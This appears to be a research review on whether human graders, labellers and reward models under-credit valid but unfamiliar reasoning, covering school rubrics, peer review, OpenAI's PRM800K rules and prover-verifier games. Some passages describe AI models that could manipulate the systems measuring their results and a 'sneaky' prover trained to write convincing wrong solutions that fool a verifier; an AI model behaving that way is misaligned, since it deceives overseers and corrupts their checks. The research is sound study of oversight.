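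These solutions used familiar physics, so the lecturers and assistants could imagine the missing steps. In a later experiment, reported in *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues, 2016), one assistant said he had usually answered questions in the same brief form and could understand what such students meant. Readers can give an argument this benefit of the doubt only if they can guess its next step. An unexpected argument usually needs more explanation to earn the same credit, and each extra line gives a grader who deducts marks for faults another place to find one. Steven's shortcut had this problem with Harry. No one has tested the two effects together by varying both the familiarity of a method and the amount of explanation.

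### Marking schemes and direct comparisons

Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft recommend a detailed marking scheme, or rubric, to prevent disagreement over marks. In their example, a pupil who gives three correct answers without working gets full marks, even when told to "show all work", so that quick pupils aren't penalised. Any working shown earns full marks only if it demonstrates understanding.

Rubrics do not always stop graders from crediting reasoning that a solution leaves out, though. Yerushalmi and colleagues gave 15 teaching assistants a rubric with separate points for stating and justifying the physical principles. The short solution to the stone problem did neither, but 73% of the assistants credited it with stating useful principles and 60% with justifying them. Using the rubric, the researchers gave it 4.0 out of ten, while the assistants gave it an average of 6.1. Several assistants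 disliked having to take points from a correct answer and said they would rather trust their intuition.

A rubric can create the opposite problem when graders do follow it. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) watched 29 university chemistry instructors mark students' written explanations. They distinguish "adaptive" grading, in which graders recognise alternative ways of expressing an idea, from "prescriptive" grading, in which graders look for the points in a rubric or an expected answer. One instructor reported looking for the word "delocalization". Another awarded a point for a single phrase that the student had probably heard in a lecture. Prescriptive grading can give too little credit to a good explanation in unexpected words and too much to a poor one that contains the expected phrase.

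Training graders to agree carries a similar risk. Morgan and Watson cite an American programme for assessing pupils' portfolios in which refined rubrics and training raised the correlation between graders from 0.53 to 0.89. Drawing on earlier work, they warn that graders who develop shared expectations may treat unusual and creative approaches as defects. If that happened, high agreement would be a sign that graders had learned to penalise the same approaches.

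Another option is to drop the rubric and ask which of two pieces of work is better. Schools call this comparative judgement, and it closely resembles how AI developers collect preferences. Tes, a British education magazine, describes a trial in which 1,700 students solved two open mathematics problems that required little content knowledge but a lot of reasoning. The organisers turned thousands of comparisons by 140 teachers into a scaled score for each piece of work.

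The organisers argue that this method cannot be gamed and does not reward exam technique, because teachers pick the best work instead of the work that best fits a description. This helps unusual solutions, which cannot lose points for missing a step listed in a mark scheme. But a teacher who finds a solution strange can pick the other piece of work without giving a reason.

### Peer review

Scientists who review each other's work face a harder version of the same task because they have no answer key. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The second result suggests that expertise can make reviewers more critical.

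Journals seem to treat novelty better. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined submissions to 49 journals and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in each paper's reference list were. Papers in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Papers in the most conventional fifth were also 16.3 points more likely to be accepted than those in the least conventional fifth. A paper can be both novel and conventional if it contains a few surprising combinations while most of its references are ordinary.

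The difference may arise because grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, while journal reviewers can see results. A novel plan may deserve a lower score if it is more likely to fail. Editors may also want surprising papers more than reviewers do, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that editors favoured novelty even among papers with similar reviews. A larger problem in applying these findings to reasoning is that both teams measured unusual combinations of topics or sources. Such measures could count a paper as novel because it joins two distant fields, even if its argument is standard, and miss an unexpected proof of a familiar theorem.

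### From teachers to paid raters

Paid raters of AI output probably have the same trouble with unfamiliar methods as Grant and Harry. They often have limited time, and Marshman and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload would push graders further towards judging correctness alone. Raters also usually see only one answer from each model, so they can't use the remedy of asking several questions within a comparison.

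Raters who cannot follow an unusual argument could consistently penalise it even if no rater prefers familiar arguments for their own sake. Suppose two proofs are equally good, and 70% of raters understand both and choose between them at random. The other 30% cannot follow the unusual proof and always choose the familiar one. The familiar proof then wins 65% of comparisons (half of 70%, plus 30%). Adding more raters would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.62.

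Choosing raters with more expertise might reduce the gap, but subject knowledge may not be enough. Among the Chinese teachers in Wang and Cai's experiment, elementary teachers, who taught pupils of the right age, gave an average of 3.05. Secondary teachers, with 17 years' experience on average, gave 2.80, about the same as the trainees. The difference seemed to come from familiarity with how pupils of that age work. The elementary teachers also disagreed with each other the most, perhaps because they relied more on their own reading of each answer.

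Other influences on teachers apply less easily to annotators. A teacher marks partly to change what the pupil does next. The Chinese teachers wanted pupils to move on from drawings to general methods, and said that examinations demanded proper written form. When one pupil added up a staircase of blocks by writing a chain like "1 + 2 = 3 + 3 = 6", which misuses the equals sign, the Chinese elementary teachers gave an average of 2.39, against 3.73 for the same sum written correctly. The American teachers gave both an average of 3.62. A teacher may also reasonably withhold marks from a valid solution that avoids the method the class has just learned, because the exercise was meant to practise it.

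Teachers are also lenient partly because they sympathise with their pupils. The teaching assistants who excused a missing explanation were thinking of a student under stress in a timed quiz, and a rater has less reason to make such allowances for a language model. Raters also have no syllabus to enforce, although a developer's instructions can serve the same purpose by asking for a particular method or level of detail. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft changed most of their graders' marks by adding three words to the pupils' instructions, so the wording of developers' instructions to raters could matter as much as the raters' own tastes.

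## What labellers of mathematical reasoning were told to mark down

OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K, its 2023 set of step labels, show how a penalty can come from the rules instead of the labellers' tastes. OpenAI published the instructions with the data. Labellers rated about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a model built from GPT-4 had written for competition mathematics problems in the MATH dataset.

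OpenAI collected the ratings in two phases. The first phase produced about 5% of them. Labellers rated several possible next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all were bad. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers worked down each one until they reached a bad step. The instructions for the second phase therefore governed nearly all the data.

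### Thirty seconds, without pencil and paper

Labellers rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. A Great step had to be correct, fit the steps before it, offer some insight and be verifiable. OpenAI defined "verifiable" partly by time, saying a labeller should need no more than about 30 seconds to confirm the step, or longer if rusty in that area of mathematics. Labellers could use a calculator, but if they felt they needed pencil and paper, they had to mark the step Bad, on the grounds that the solution had not explained it well enough. A step could also rely on a theorem that a quick Google search would turn up, but was Bad if the theorem was more obscure than that.

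A false step and a true step that takes two minutes to check therefore get the same label. This is often reasonable, since a labeller who cannot check a step can only guess whether it is right, and the opaque answer to the tournament problem deserves a low mark under almost any standard. But checking time depends partly on the labeller, who recognises a familiar technique immediately but may need paper for an equally simple new one. OpenAI allowed extra time for labellers who were rusty in a subject such as trigonometry, but not for unfamiliar methods.

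Many unexpected arguments would still pass because labellers could check them within the time limit. The loser-counting argument takes seconds to check. One example in the instructions is to find the last digit of 2^10,000, which a solution might begin by listing powers of 2 and their last digits. OpenAI asked labellers to rate the first several powers Great and to switch to Okay somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10, because by then listing more powers delayed the critical observation that the digits repeat. A less expected solution is to rewrite the number as 16^2,500 and point out that every power of 16 ends in 6, which a labeller can check mentally.

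Labellers also had to give a Bad rating to a step that suggested something "unreasonable for this problem". This rule was riskier for unconventional reasoning, because it can mean judging an approach before it has produced anything. Phase 2 labelling also stopped at the first Bad step, so if a labeller rejected an odd-looking second step, nobody rated the later steps that might have shown what it was for.

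### Allowances for unexpected approaches

OpenAI showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, which Lightman and colleagues say they withheld to avoid biasing labellers towards one path. As another precaution, when several candidate steps were good in phase 1, the solution continued from one chosen at random rather than from the labeller's favourite.

Labellers could also give a high rating to a step that proved to be in the wrong direction. OpenAI counted such a step as insightful if a smart human might reasonably try it and the direction was not obviously wrong at once. It wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. This rule allows for exploration, but only the kind that a labeller can imagine a person doing, so an approach that works but that no person would think of might still look unreasonable.

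The Okay rating gave labellers a milder way to express doubt. Lightman and colleagues describe it as suitable for a poor suggestion that is "technically still valid", but their more detailed definition also requires an Okay step to be reasonable. A valid but strange step could therefore be rated either Okay or Bad. OpenAI admitted in the instructions that the distinction could be fuzzy and told labellers that they need not be completely systematic about it. The choice mattered because OpenAI's main scoring method treated Okay steps as good, while a Bad step ended the labelling.

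Labellers could give a conventional step an Okay, so the rating did not necessarily reflect dislike of unfamiliar reasoning. In a sample record that OpenAI published, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's second step proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for shared factors. The labeller rated this step only Okay, although it is the standard method and the one in the dataset's reference solution. The third step factored 200,000 incorrectly and got a Bad.

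### The labellers and the solutions they saw

Before phase 2, OpenAI gave every labeller 30 screening questions on which its researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. It admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It then mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling and removed labellers whose work declined too much. It also wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

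These checks would catch careless labellers but not a blind spot that labellers shared with the researchers. If a researcher had marked a valid step Bad because it needed pencil and paper, a labeller would have had to mark it Bad too in order to agree. Morgan and Watson warned of a similar risk when schools train graders to share expectations. The labels also contain ordinary errors. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that PRM800K's labels are about 80% accurate, but doesn't say whether the errors are mostly too harsh or too lenient.

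Labellers also saw an unrepresentative sample of solutions. In each round of phase 2, OpenAI ranked solutions with the current version of its reward model and mostly showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. As a result, only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in phase 1. Most of the correct phase 2 solutions were ones that the researchers had inserted deliberately or that the automatic answer check had misgraded. A high-scoring solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake that the reward model has missed, so labelling it is especially informative. In a smaller simulation, Lightman and colleagues estimated that a similar method needed about 2.6 times less data than labelling solutions at random.

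Labellers who find a mistake in most solutions will probably come to expect one, and an unfamiliar step is an obvious place to look for it. The selection also left the reward model with few examples of fully correct solutions, conventional or not. The model still had many examples of good individual steps, since labellers accepted 74.1% of the steps they rated in phase 2. An unusual opening could therefore earn a good rating even if the solution later went wrong.

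Labellers could also give up on a solution that was taking too long, and OpenAI left unfinished labelling out of the training data. A valid solution abandoned because it was hard to follow therefore didn't get a Bad rating, but the reward model also didn't learn that it was valid.

### How one doubtful step affects a solution's score

OpenAI's practice of multiplying step probabilities can put a valid but unfamiliar solution below a flawed one. Suppose a conventional solution has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.98. An unconventional solution is the same except that one unfamiliar step gets 0.5, and a third solution contains a mistake that the reward model does not notice, so all ten of its steps get 0.95. The table gives the scores of these invented solutions under OpenAI's rule and two alternatives:

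| Solution | Product of the steps | Lowest step | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional and valid | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Valid, with one unfamiliar step | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Flawed, but familiar throughout | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The flawed solution scores higher than the unconventional one under all three rules. Under OpenAI's rule, the two would tie if the unfamiliar step had a probability of about 0.72. Averaging penalises the unconventional solution least, but Zeng and colleagues found that, for their reward model, scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step worked better than averaging.

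Lightman and colleagues show a flawed solution containing a plausible mistake that the reward model failed to detect. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour, and gets 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so the answer is 1/3.

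Breaking a hard step into several easy ones would satisfy the 30-second rule but lower the product of the step scores. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this product is slightly biased against longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.67 for twenty.

When one model labels data for another, uncertainty about a step can also become a definite negative label. For experiments on smaller reward models, OpenAI used the large one as the labeller and counted a step as incorrect whenever the large model gave a negative label a probability above 20%. It chose this threshold because the large model rated steps slightly too favourably. If the large model gave a valid but unfamiliar step a 50% chance of being bad, the smaller model would be trained to treat that step as incorrect.

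### Evidence that the penalty was small

OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that its reward model strongly penalised unusual solutions. In the main test, the GPT-4-based model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, the reward model chose the highest-scoring one for each problem, and a program checked its final answer. Lightman and colleagues report that the chosen answer was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model that OpenAI had trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

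A reward model that only favoured whatever the solution-writing model usually did would have trouble beating the most common answer. OpenAI's reward model solved 43 more of the 500 problems than the most common answer did, so on at least 43 problems it picked a correct answer that was not the most common one. The difference was larger on 84 problems from recent AMC 10 and AMC 12 competitions for American school pupils, with 100 solutions each, where the reward model solved 53.2% and the most common answer 32.8%. This does not show that the reward model accepted unconventional methods, because an uncommon answer can still come from a conventional method carried out without mistakes.

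Lightman and colleagues also tried counting Okay steps as bad when scoring solutions. The share of correct answers fell from 78.2% to 77.4%, a difference of four problems. When they scored each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores, the same change raised the share from 77.6% to 77.8%. If labellers often gave Okay to strange but valid steps, penalising those steps seems to have made little difference to accuracy. The comparison does not show the effect of penalising valid steps that labellers rated Bad, because all four versions penalise them.

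Accuracy is also a weak test of whether the reward model penalises unconventional methods, because the model needs to find only one correct solution among as many as 1,860. It could rank every unconventional solution below every conventional one without losing accuracy on problems that can be solved either way.

Problems with very few correct solutions are therefore more informative. One such problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Only 0.1% of the model's attempts succeeded, about two in 1,860, and the reward model gave its highest score to a correct solution. That solution applies a series of trigonometric identities in an order that Lightman and colleagues call "not-at-all obvious" and arrives at −√3. It takes more than 20 steps, but the bias against long solutions did not stop it from getting the highest score.

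This solution also fits the labelling rules very well. The reward model found an unexpected route, but each identity in it is standard and each line makes a small change that a reader can check quickly. If the solution had jumped from the original expression to −√3 in one line, a labeller would have needed pencil and paper to check it and would have had to mark the line Bad.

Two other examples also fit what the instructions allowed. For a problem that the model solved in 4.5% of attempts, the reward model's top-ranked solution factored *x*⁴ + 4 with the Sophie Germain identity, a named result that a labeller could easily look up. The other problem asked for an odd number *t* below 23 such that the product of *t* and *t* + 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The top-ranked solution guessed values, rejected one that failed, found that *t* = 4 worked but was even, and then reached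 the correct answer of 17. It ranked first despite the unsuccessful guesses.

Lightman and colleagues describe these examples as cherry-picked, so the examples show that the reward model can recognise a rare solution but not how often it does. OpenAI released the scored solutions to all 500 problems, so other researchers could take the problems with only a few correct solutions and count how often the reward model ranked a wrong one higher. They would still have to read the solutions to check whether the method is unusual, since a correct solution may be rare only because the problem is hard.

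OpenAI also did not use the reward model to train the solution-writing model in this study. The results concern which finished solution the reward model selects, so they cannot show whether a model trained to score highly would abandon unusual methods.

### A count nobody seems to have published

A more direct way to look for under-crediting would be to count the PRM800K solutions that reached the correct answer but contained a step marked Bad. Some would have reached it by luck, as in the toy example Lightman (2023) gives in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk on OpenAI's forum, of a solution to *x*² = 4 that gets the right answer through some wrong steps. Others might be valid solutions that a labeller found too slow to check. Nobody seems to have published a count of either kind, and neither can be derived from the 13.2% figure, which does not separate correct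 answers that labellers approved throughout from correct answers with a rejected step.

The released data, at least for phase 2, would allow a researcher to count the solutions that reached the correct answer but were marked as containing an error. Each record includes the model's final answer, the correct answer, the rating of every step that the labeller reached and the reason that labelling stopped. The researcher could remove the screening and quality-control questions, use OpenAI's published grading code to find the solutions with correct answers, and count those where labelling stopped because of an error. The grading code sometimes rejects correct answers, so a person should check rejected answers that closely resemble the correct one.

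Mathematicians would then have to read each rejected step and decide whether it was false, valid but slow to check, or valid but apparently unreasonable, because the published ratings do not distinguish these cases. The resulting share would describe only the correct solutions that entered phase 2, which were far from a random sample.

OpenAI gave every labeller the same solutions for the quality-control questions, so researchers could also use them to test whether labellers disagreed more about unusual steps than about ordinary ones of similar difficulty.

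### The same rule in later datasets

Labelling instructions for mathematics do not have to mention ease of checking. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had annotators mark the first "major mistake", a step that was incorrect or would have to be undone for the solution to succeed. The annotators did, however, see a reference solution.

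Other researchers have used a version of OpenAI's standard. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators looked for correct answers with faulty reasoning. The listed faults included a "jump in reasoning", in which a solution skips essential steps to reach the answer. Annotators could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. They could therefore fail a short but sound argument for leaving out steps and pass a fuller one that contained a small mistake.

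Zeng and colleagues adapted OpenAI's rules into a prompt for a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which labelled solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. They instructed it to mark a step Bad if checking it required detailed calculations or obscure references. They dropped the 30-second limit and left the model to decide how much effort was too much. They also invited it to consult a reference explanation, the kind of help that OpenAI had withheld to avoid bias, although their template for each question has space only for the correct answer.

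The model flagged a bad step in 47,163 of 84,098 solutions. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the labels that marked a solution fully correct, but only 70% of those that marked an error. Some of the disputed errors may have been valid steps that were hard to check, but the paper does not break them down.

The detailed rules did not make the model harsher overall. When Zeng and colleagues removed both the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt, agreement on the correct solutions fell from 83% to 7%, apparently because the model rejected nearly all of them. Because they removed both at once, it is unclear how much of the leniency came from the definitions and how much from having the correct answer.

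### Obscure theorems in the Open Proof Corpus

Expert judges followed a similar rule when they graded whole proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that language models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect, and could consult a reference solution where one was available.

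The judges had to fail a proof that cited a theorem they could not immediately find online. A theorem with a Wikipedia article was acceptable. They counted a proof as correct if it would earn at least five points out of seven, even if it had a small computational mistake or an easily fixed gap. A flawless proof could therefore fail because it used a real but obscure theorem, while a slightly faulty proof passed.

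Judges had a practical reason to distrust citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the study, cited the same 2004 Olympiad geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, at points where it seemed stuck. A judge who tracked down every such reference would grade far fewer proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had also warned the models that a proof would score zero if it used results from research papers beyond school or early university mathematics. A judge who failed a proof for this was partly enforcing an instruction, like the graders who took marks from pupils for not showing their work.

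The rule applies to unfamiliar sources more than to unfamiliar arguments. A model could avoid being marked down by proving the obscure result from scratch, however strange the proof. Judges could decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted. This avoids an unfair mark but leaves some of the proofs that are hardest to follow out of the evidence, as with the solutions that OpenAI's labellers gave up on.

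Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one had overlooked an error. Dekoninck and colleagues do not report how many proofs failed only because of an obscure citation, but someone could count them using the short justifications the judges wrote for each label.

Dekoninck and colleagues repeated the rule in their prompts for LLM judges and trained a small judge of their own on 1,733 of the labelled proofs. Training raised its agreement with the human labels from 70.7% to 83.8%. In both training and testing, the judge was scored against labels from people who had followed the rule, so it was marked wrong if it accepted a valid proof that they had failed for using an obscure theorem.

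## Experiments that compare rewarding the answer with rewarding the reasoning

A developer who rewards only correct final answers doesn't need labellers to judge whether an unfamiliar step is reasonable. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind give several reasons for grading the reasoning anyway. A pupil who asks for help needs correct steps, because an answer without an understandable explanation can cause more confusion than understanding. People sometimes need to see an answer's sources before they can rely on it. A model rewarded only for results may also find strategies that nobody understands, some of which could manipulate the people or systems that measure the results.

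Uesato and colleagues give computer chip design as an example of a task where rewarding results works better. Engineers can train a model to lay out a chip by measuring the chip's power consumption and area, even if they don't know why a layout works. They would need detailed expert knowledge to grade each design decision. Grading the reasoning favours steps that people understand, and Uesato and colleagues, like Lightman and colleagues, count this as an advantage.

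### A comparison on school mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. Every version started from the same language model. For one version, the researchers checked only the final answers. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and they trained it on those that reached the correct answer. They trained another version to imitate the worked solutions that people had written for the dataset.

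They also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the correct answer, while the process reward model learned from people's labels for individual steps. They used these models to choose among 96 finished solutions, and in some versions they also used them to provide the training signal.

People then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each version. They counted a solution as having a reasoning error if at least one step was incorrect.

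| What the model learned from | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
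| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training with answer checks alone produced almost as many correct answers as training on human-written solutions, but many more of those answers were reached through faulty steps. Feedback on the steps did not reduce accuracy, so there is no sign that it removed methods the model needed. However, the problems were school word problems, which rarely need an unusual method.

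The reasoning-error figures are averages over two raters who often disagreed. For the model in the top row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. So exactly one rater found a mistake in about 24% of solutions, three times the share in which both did. Some of these may be real mistakes that the other rater missed, and others may be valid steps that one rater found odd, but Uesato and colleagues did not separate the two.

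Their own example of a reasoning error is partly a matter of wording, because the calculation is what a teacher would expect but the sentence explaining it makes no sense. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 again to get 12.

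The outcome reward model was trained without step labels, yet its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Still, a developer who trains a reward model on answers alone may end up with one that judges steps by standards nobody chose. Checking answers directly, instead of using a reward model, avoids this problem.

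### Right answers with wrong steps

Rewarding only the final answer still encourages any wrong steps in a solution that reaches the correct answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged each step separately in 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote for mathematics problems. Of the 388 solutions with correct answers, exactly half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all the steps in these 388 solutions were wrong.

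The opposite mistake was even more common. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and an answer-only reward would discourage them. Valid reasoning can therefore get too little credit even when no rater is involved. If a model has had little practice with an unusual method and often makes an error near the end, training on answers will discourage the method's valid opening steps as well as the error.

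In 18 solutions, every step was judged correct but the answer was marked wrong. The judging may have missed a mistake, or there may be another cause, such as an unfinished solution or a faulty answer key.

Xie and colleagues then trained models with a separate reward for each step. An LLM judge checked the steps against criteria written for the problem. A solution could earn up to 0.8 points for standard reasoning and up to 1.0 for extras such as an alternative solution path, and could lose up to 1.0 for known faults, including logical leaps. A reward for reasoning can therefore give credit for an unusual approach, at least when the criteria include it.

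They compared this with an existing method that gives each solution a single score from a similar list. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Average accuracy across six tests rose by 3.57 percentage points. The single score had also rewarded visible effort, and the model trained on it kept rewriting and rechecking earlier steps in 48.1% of its solutions, compared with 26.5% for the model trained with step-by-step rewards.

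Models seem to give more lucky answers on harder problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers in which a model had replaced an essential step with a shortcut such as guessing or a numerical search. A panel of LLM judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the panel flagged 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, a much weaker model than the others, and 8.2% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

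Ren and colleagues count a method as a shortcut only if it both differs from the reference solution and fails to establish the answer. One of their main examples does not seem to meet this definition. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues object that this replaces the intended number theory with a search, and that the model verified only the product. But every whole number has just one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is correct and unique.

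Calling that solution a shortcut makes sense if the aim is to test a particular skill, as a teacher might do when pupils are meant to practise a method they have just learned. But a developer who used the same judgement as a training reward would penalise valid reasoning for being unexpected.

Ren and colleagues compared the panel's judgements with those of experts with doctorates, who labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Of the 95 solutions it flagged, an expert had accepted 32. Ren and colleagues treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported. That is reasonable for the overall rate, but a flag on any one solution is weak evidence against it.

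Forbidding shortcuts also lowered accuracy, from 41.5% to 33.3%, when Ren and colleagues gave three strong models increasingly strict instructions against them and allowed the models to decline problems. Most of the correct answers lost were ones the panel had rejected. In physics, though, asking models to state their planned derivation in advance cut the share of correct answers reached without shortcuts from 26.7% to 20.9%, because the models declined some problems they could have solved properly.

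By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that correct answers reached by invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a correct worked solution. They attribute the result to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which means invalid reasoning will rarely produce the right one.

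These findings are probably compatible. MATH-500 is much easier than Humanity's Last Exam, and Ren and colleagues also found few shortcuts on easy problems. Xie and colleagues studied a small model that failed most of its problems, and they counted every wrong step, even if it did not affect the answer. Nobody has applied all three methods to the same solutions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the problems and how much from the judges.

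Lucky answers were also common when Wang and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses, a task where guessing is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human preference, its stated reasons were flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for one small reward model. Wang and colleagues got better results by also rewarding a judge when its main criticisms resembled those that people had written. This discourages guessing, but it could also teach the judge to repeat people's mistaken objections to unfamiliar work.

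### The cost of solutions that people can check

Training a model for correctness alone can make its solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and their accuracy and speed both fell as training went on. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

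Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to predict which are correct. In half of the games the prover is "helpful" and should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the other half it is "sneaky" and should write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The researchers add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

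The helpful prover's reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for the same problem. If a solution scores 0.3 above average, the reward is 0.3 if the answer is correct and −0.3 if it is wrong. If a solution scores below average, the reward is −1, even if the answer is correct. A correct solution that scores slightly below average therefore earns less than a wrong one that scores slightly above it.

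This is an explicit penalty on correct but unconvincing reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues included it because they wanted to prioritise convincing the verifier. They also tried a reward that ranked every correct solution above every wrong one, but training went less well.

After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model. The prover also became more accurate, but it gained only about half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax".

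Part of this loss of accuracy could come from the prover giving up some methods. A small verifier will give a low score to a valid argument that it cannot follow, so the prover will learn to avoid such arguments. But Kirchner and colleagues did not sort the solutions by method, and they describe the solutions to these problems as quite standardised. The prover may have lost accuracy for other reasons, such as double-checking its work less.

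The game worked well when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. When the verifier was ten times smaller still, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they also suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check the work at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed strongly but its solutions did not stay legible.

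They suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem freely and another rewrote its solution for readers. Kim and Lee tested this with small models. They first trained a solver for correctness, then a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form a verifier could check. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer or made a wrong answer look convincing.

The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions of its solutions were 56.9% accurate. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable got only 22.3% right. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of using a separate translator, because the single model could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could also explain its low accuracy. They did not ask people to check the solutions, although they observed that the translator's output became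 shorter and more structured.

A translator lets the solver use any method that works, because the verifier never sees the solver's original solution. But the translator may replace an unusual argument with a familiar one that reaches the same answer. In the tournament problem, for example, the solver could count losers, and the reader might see only a sum over the rounds.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up less to make its model's reasoning readable. R1-Zero, the predecessor of its R1 model, learned to reason entirely from automatic checks of its answers and format. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company explains that it skipped the usual training on human-written reasoning because human patterns might limit what the model explored. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

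When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced the model's performance. The reward penalises an unusual way of writing rather than an unusual method, so the result shows only that a mild preference about presentation can reduce performance.

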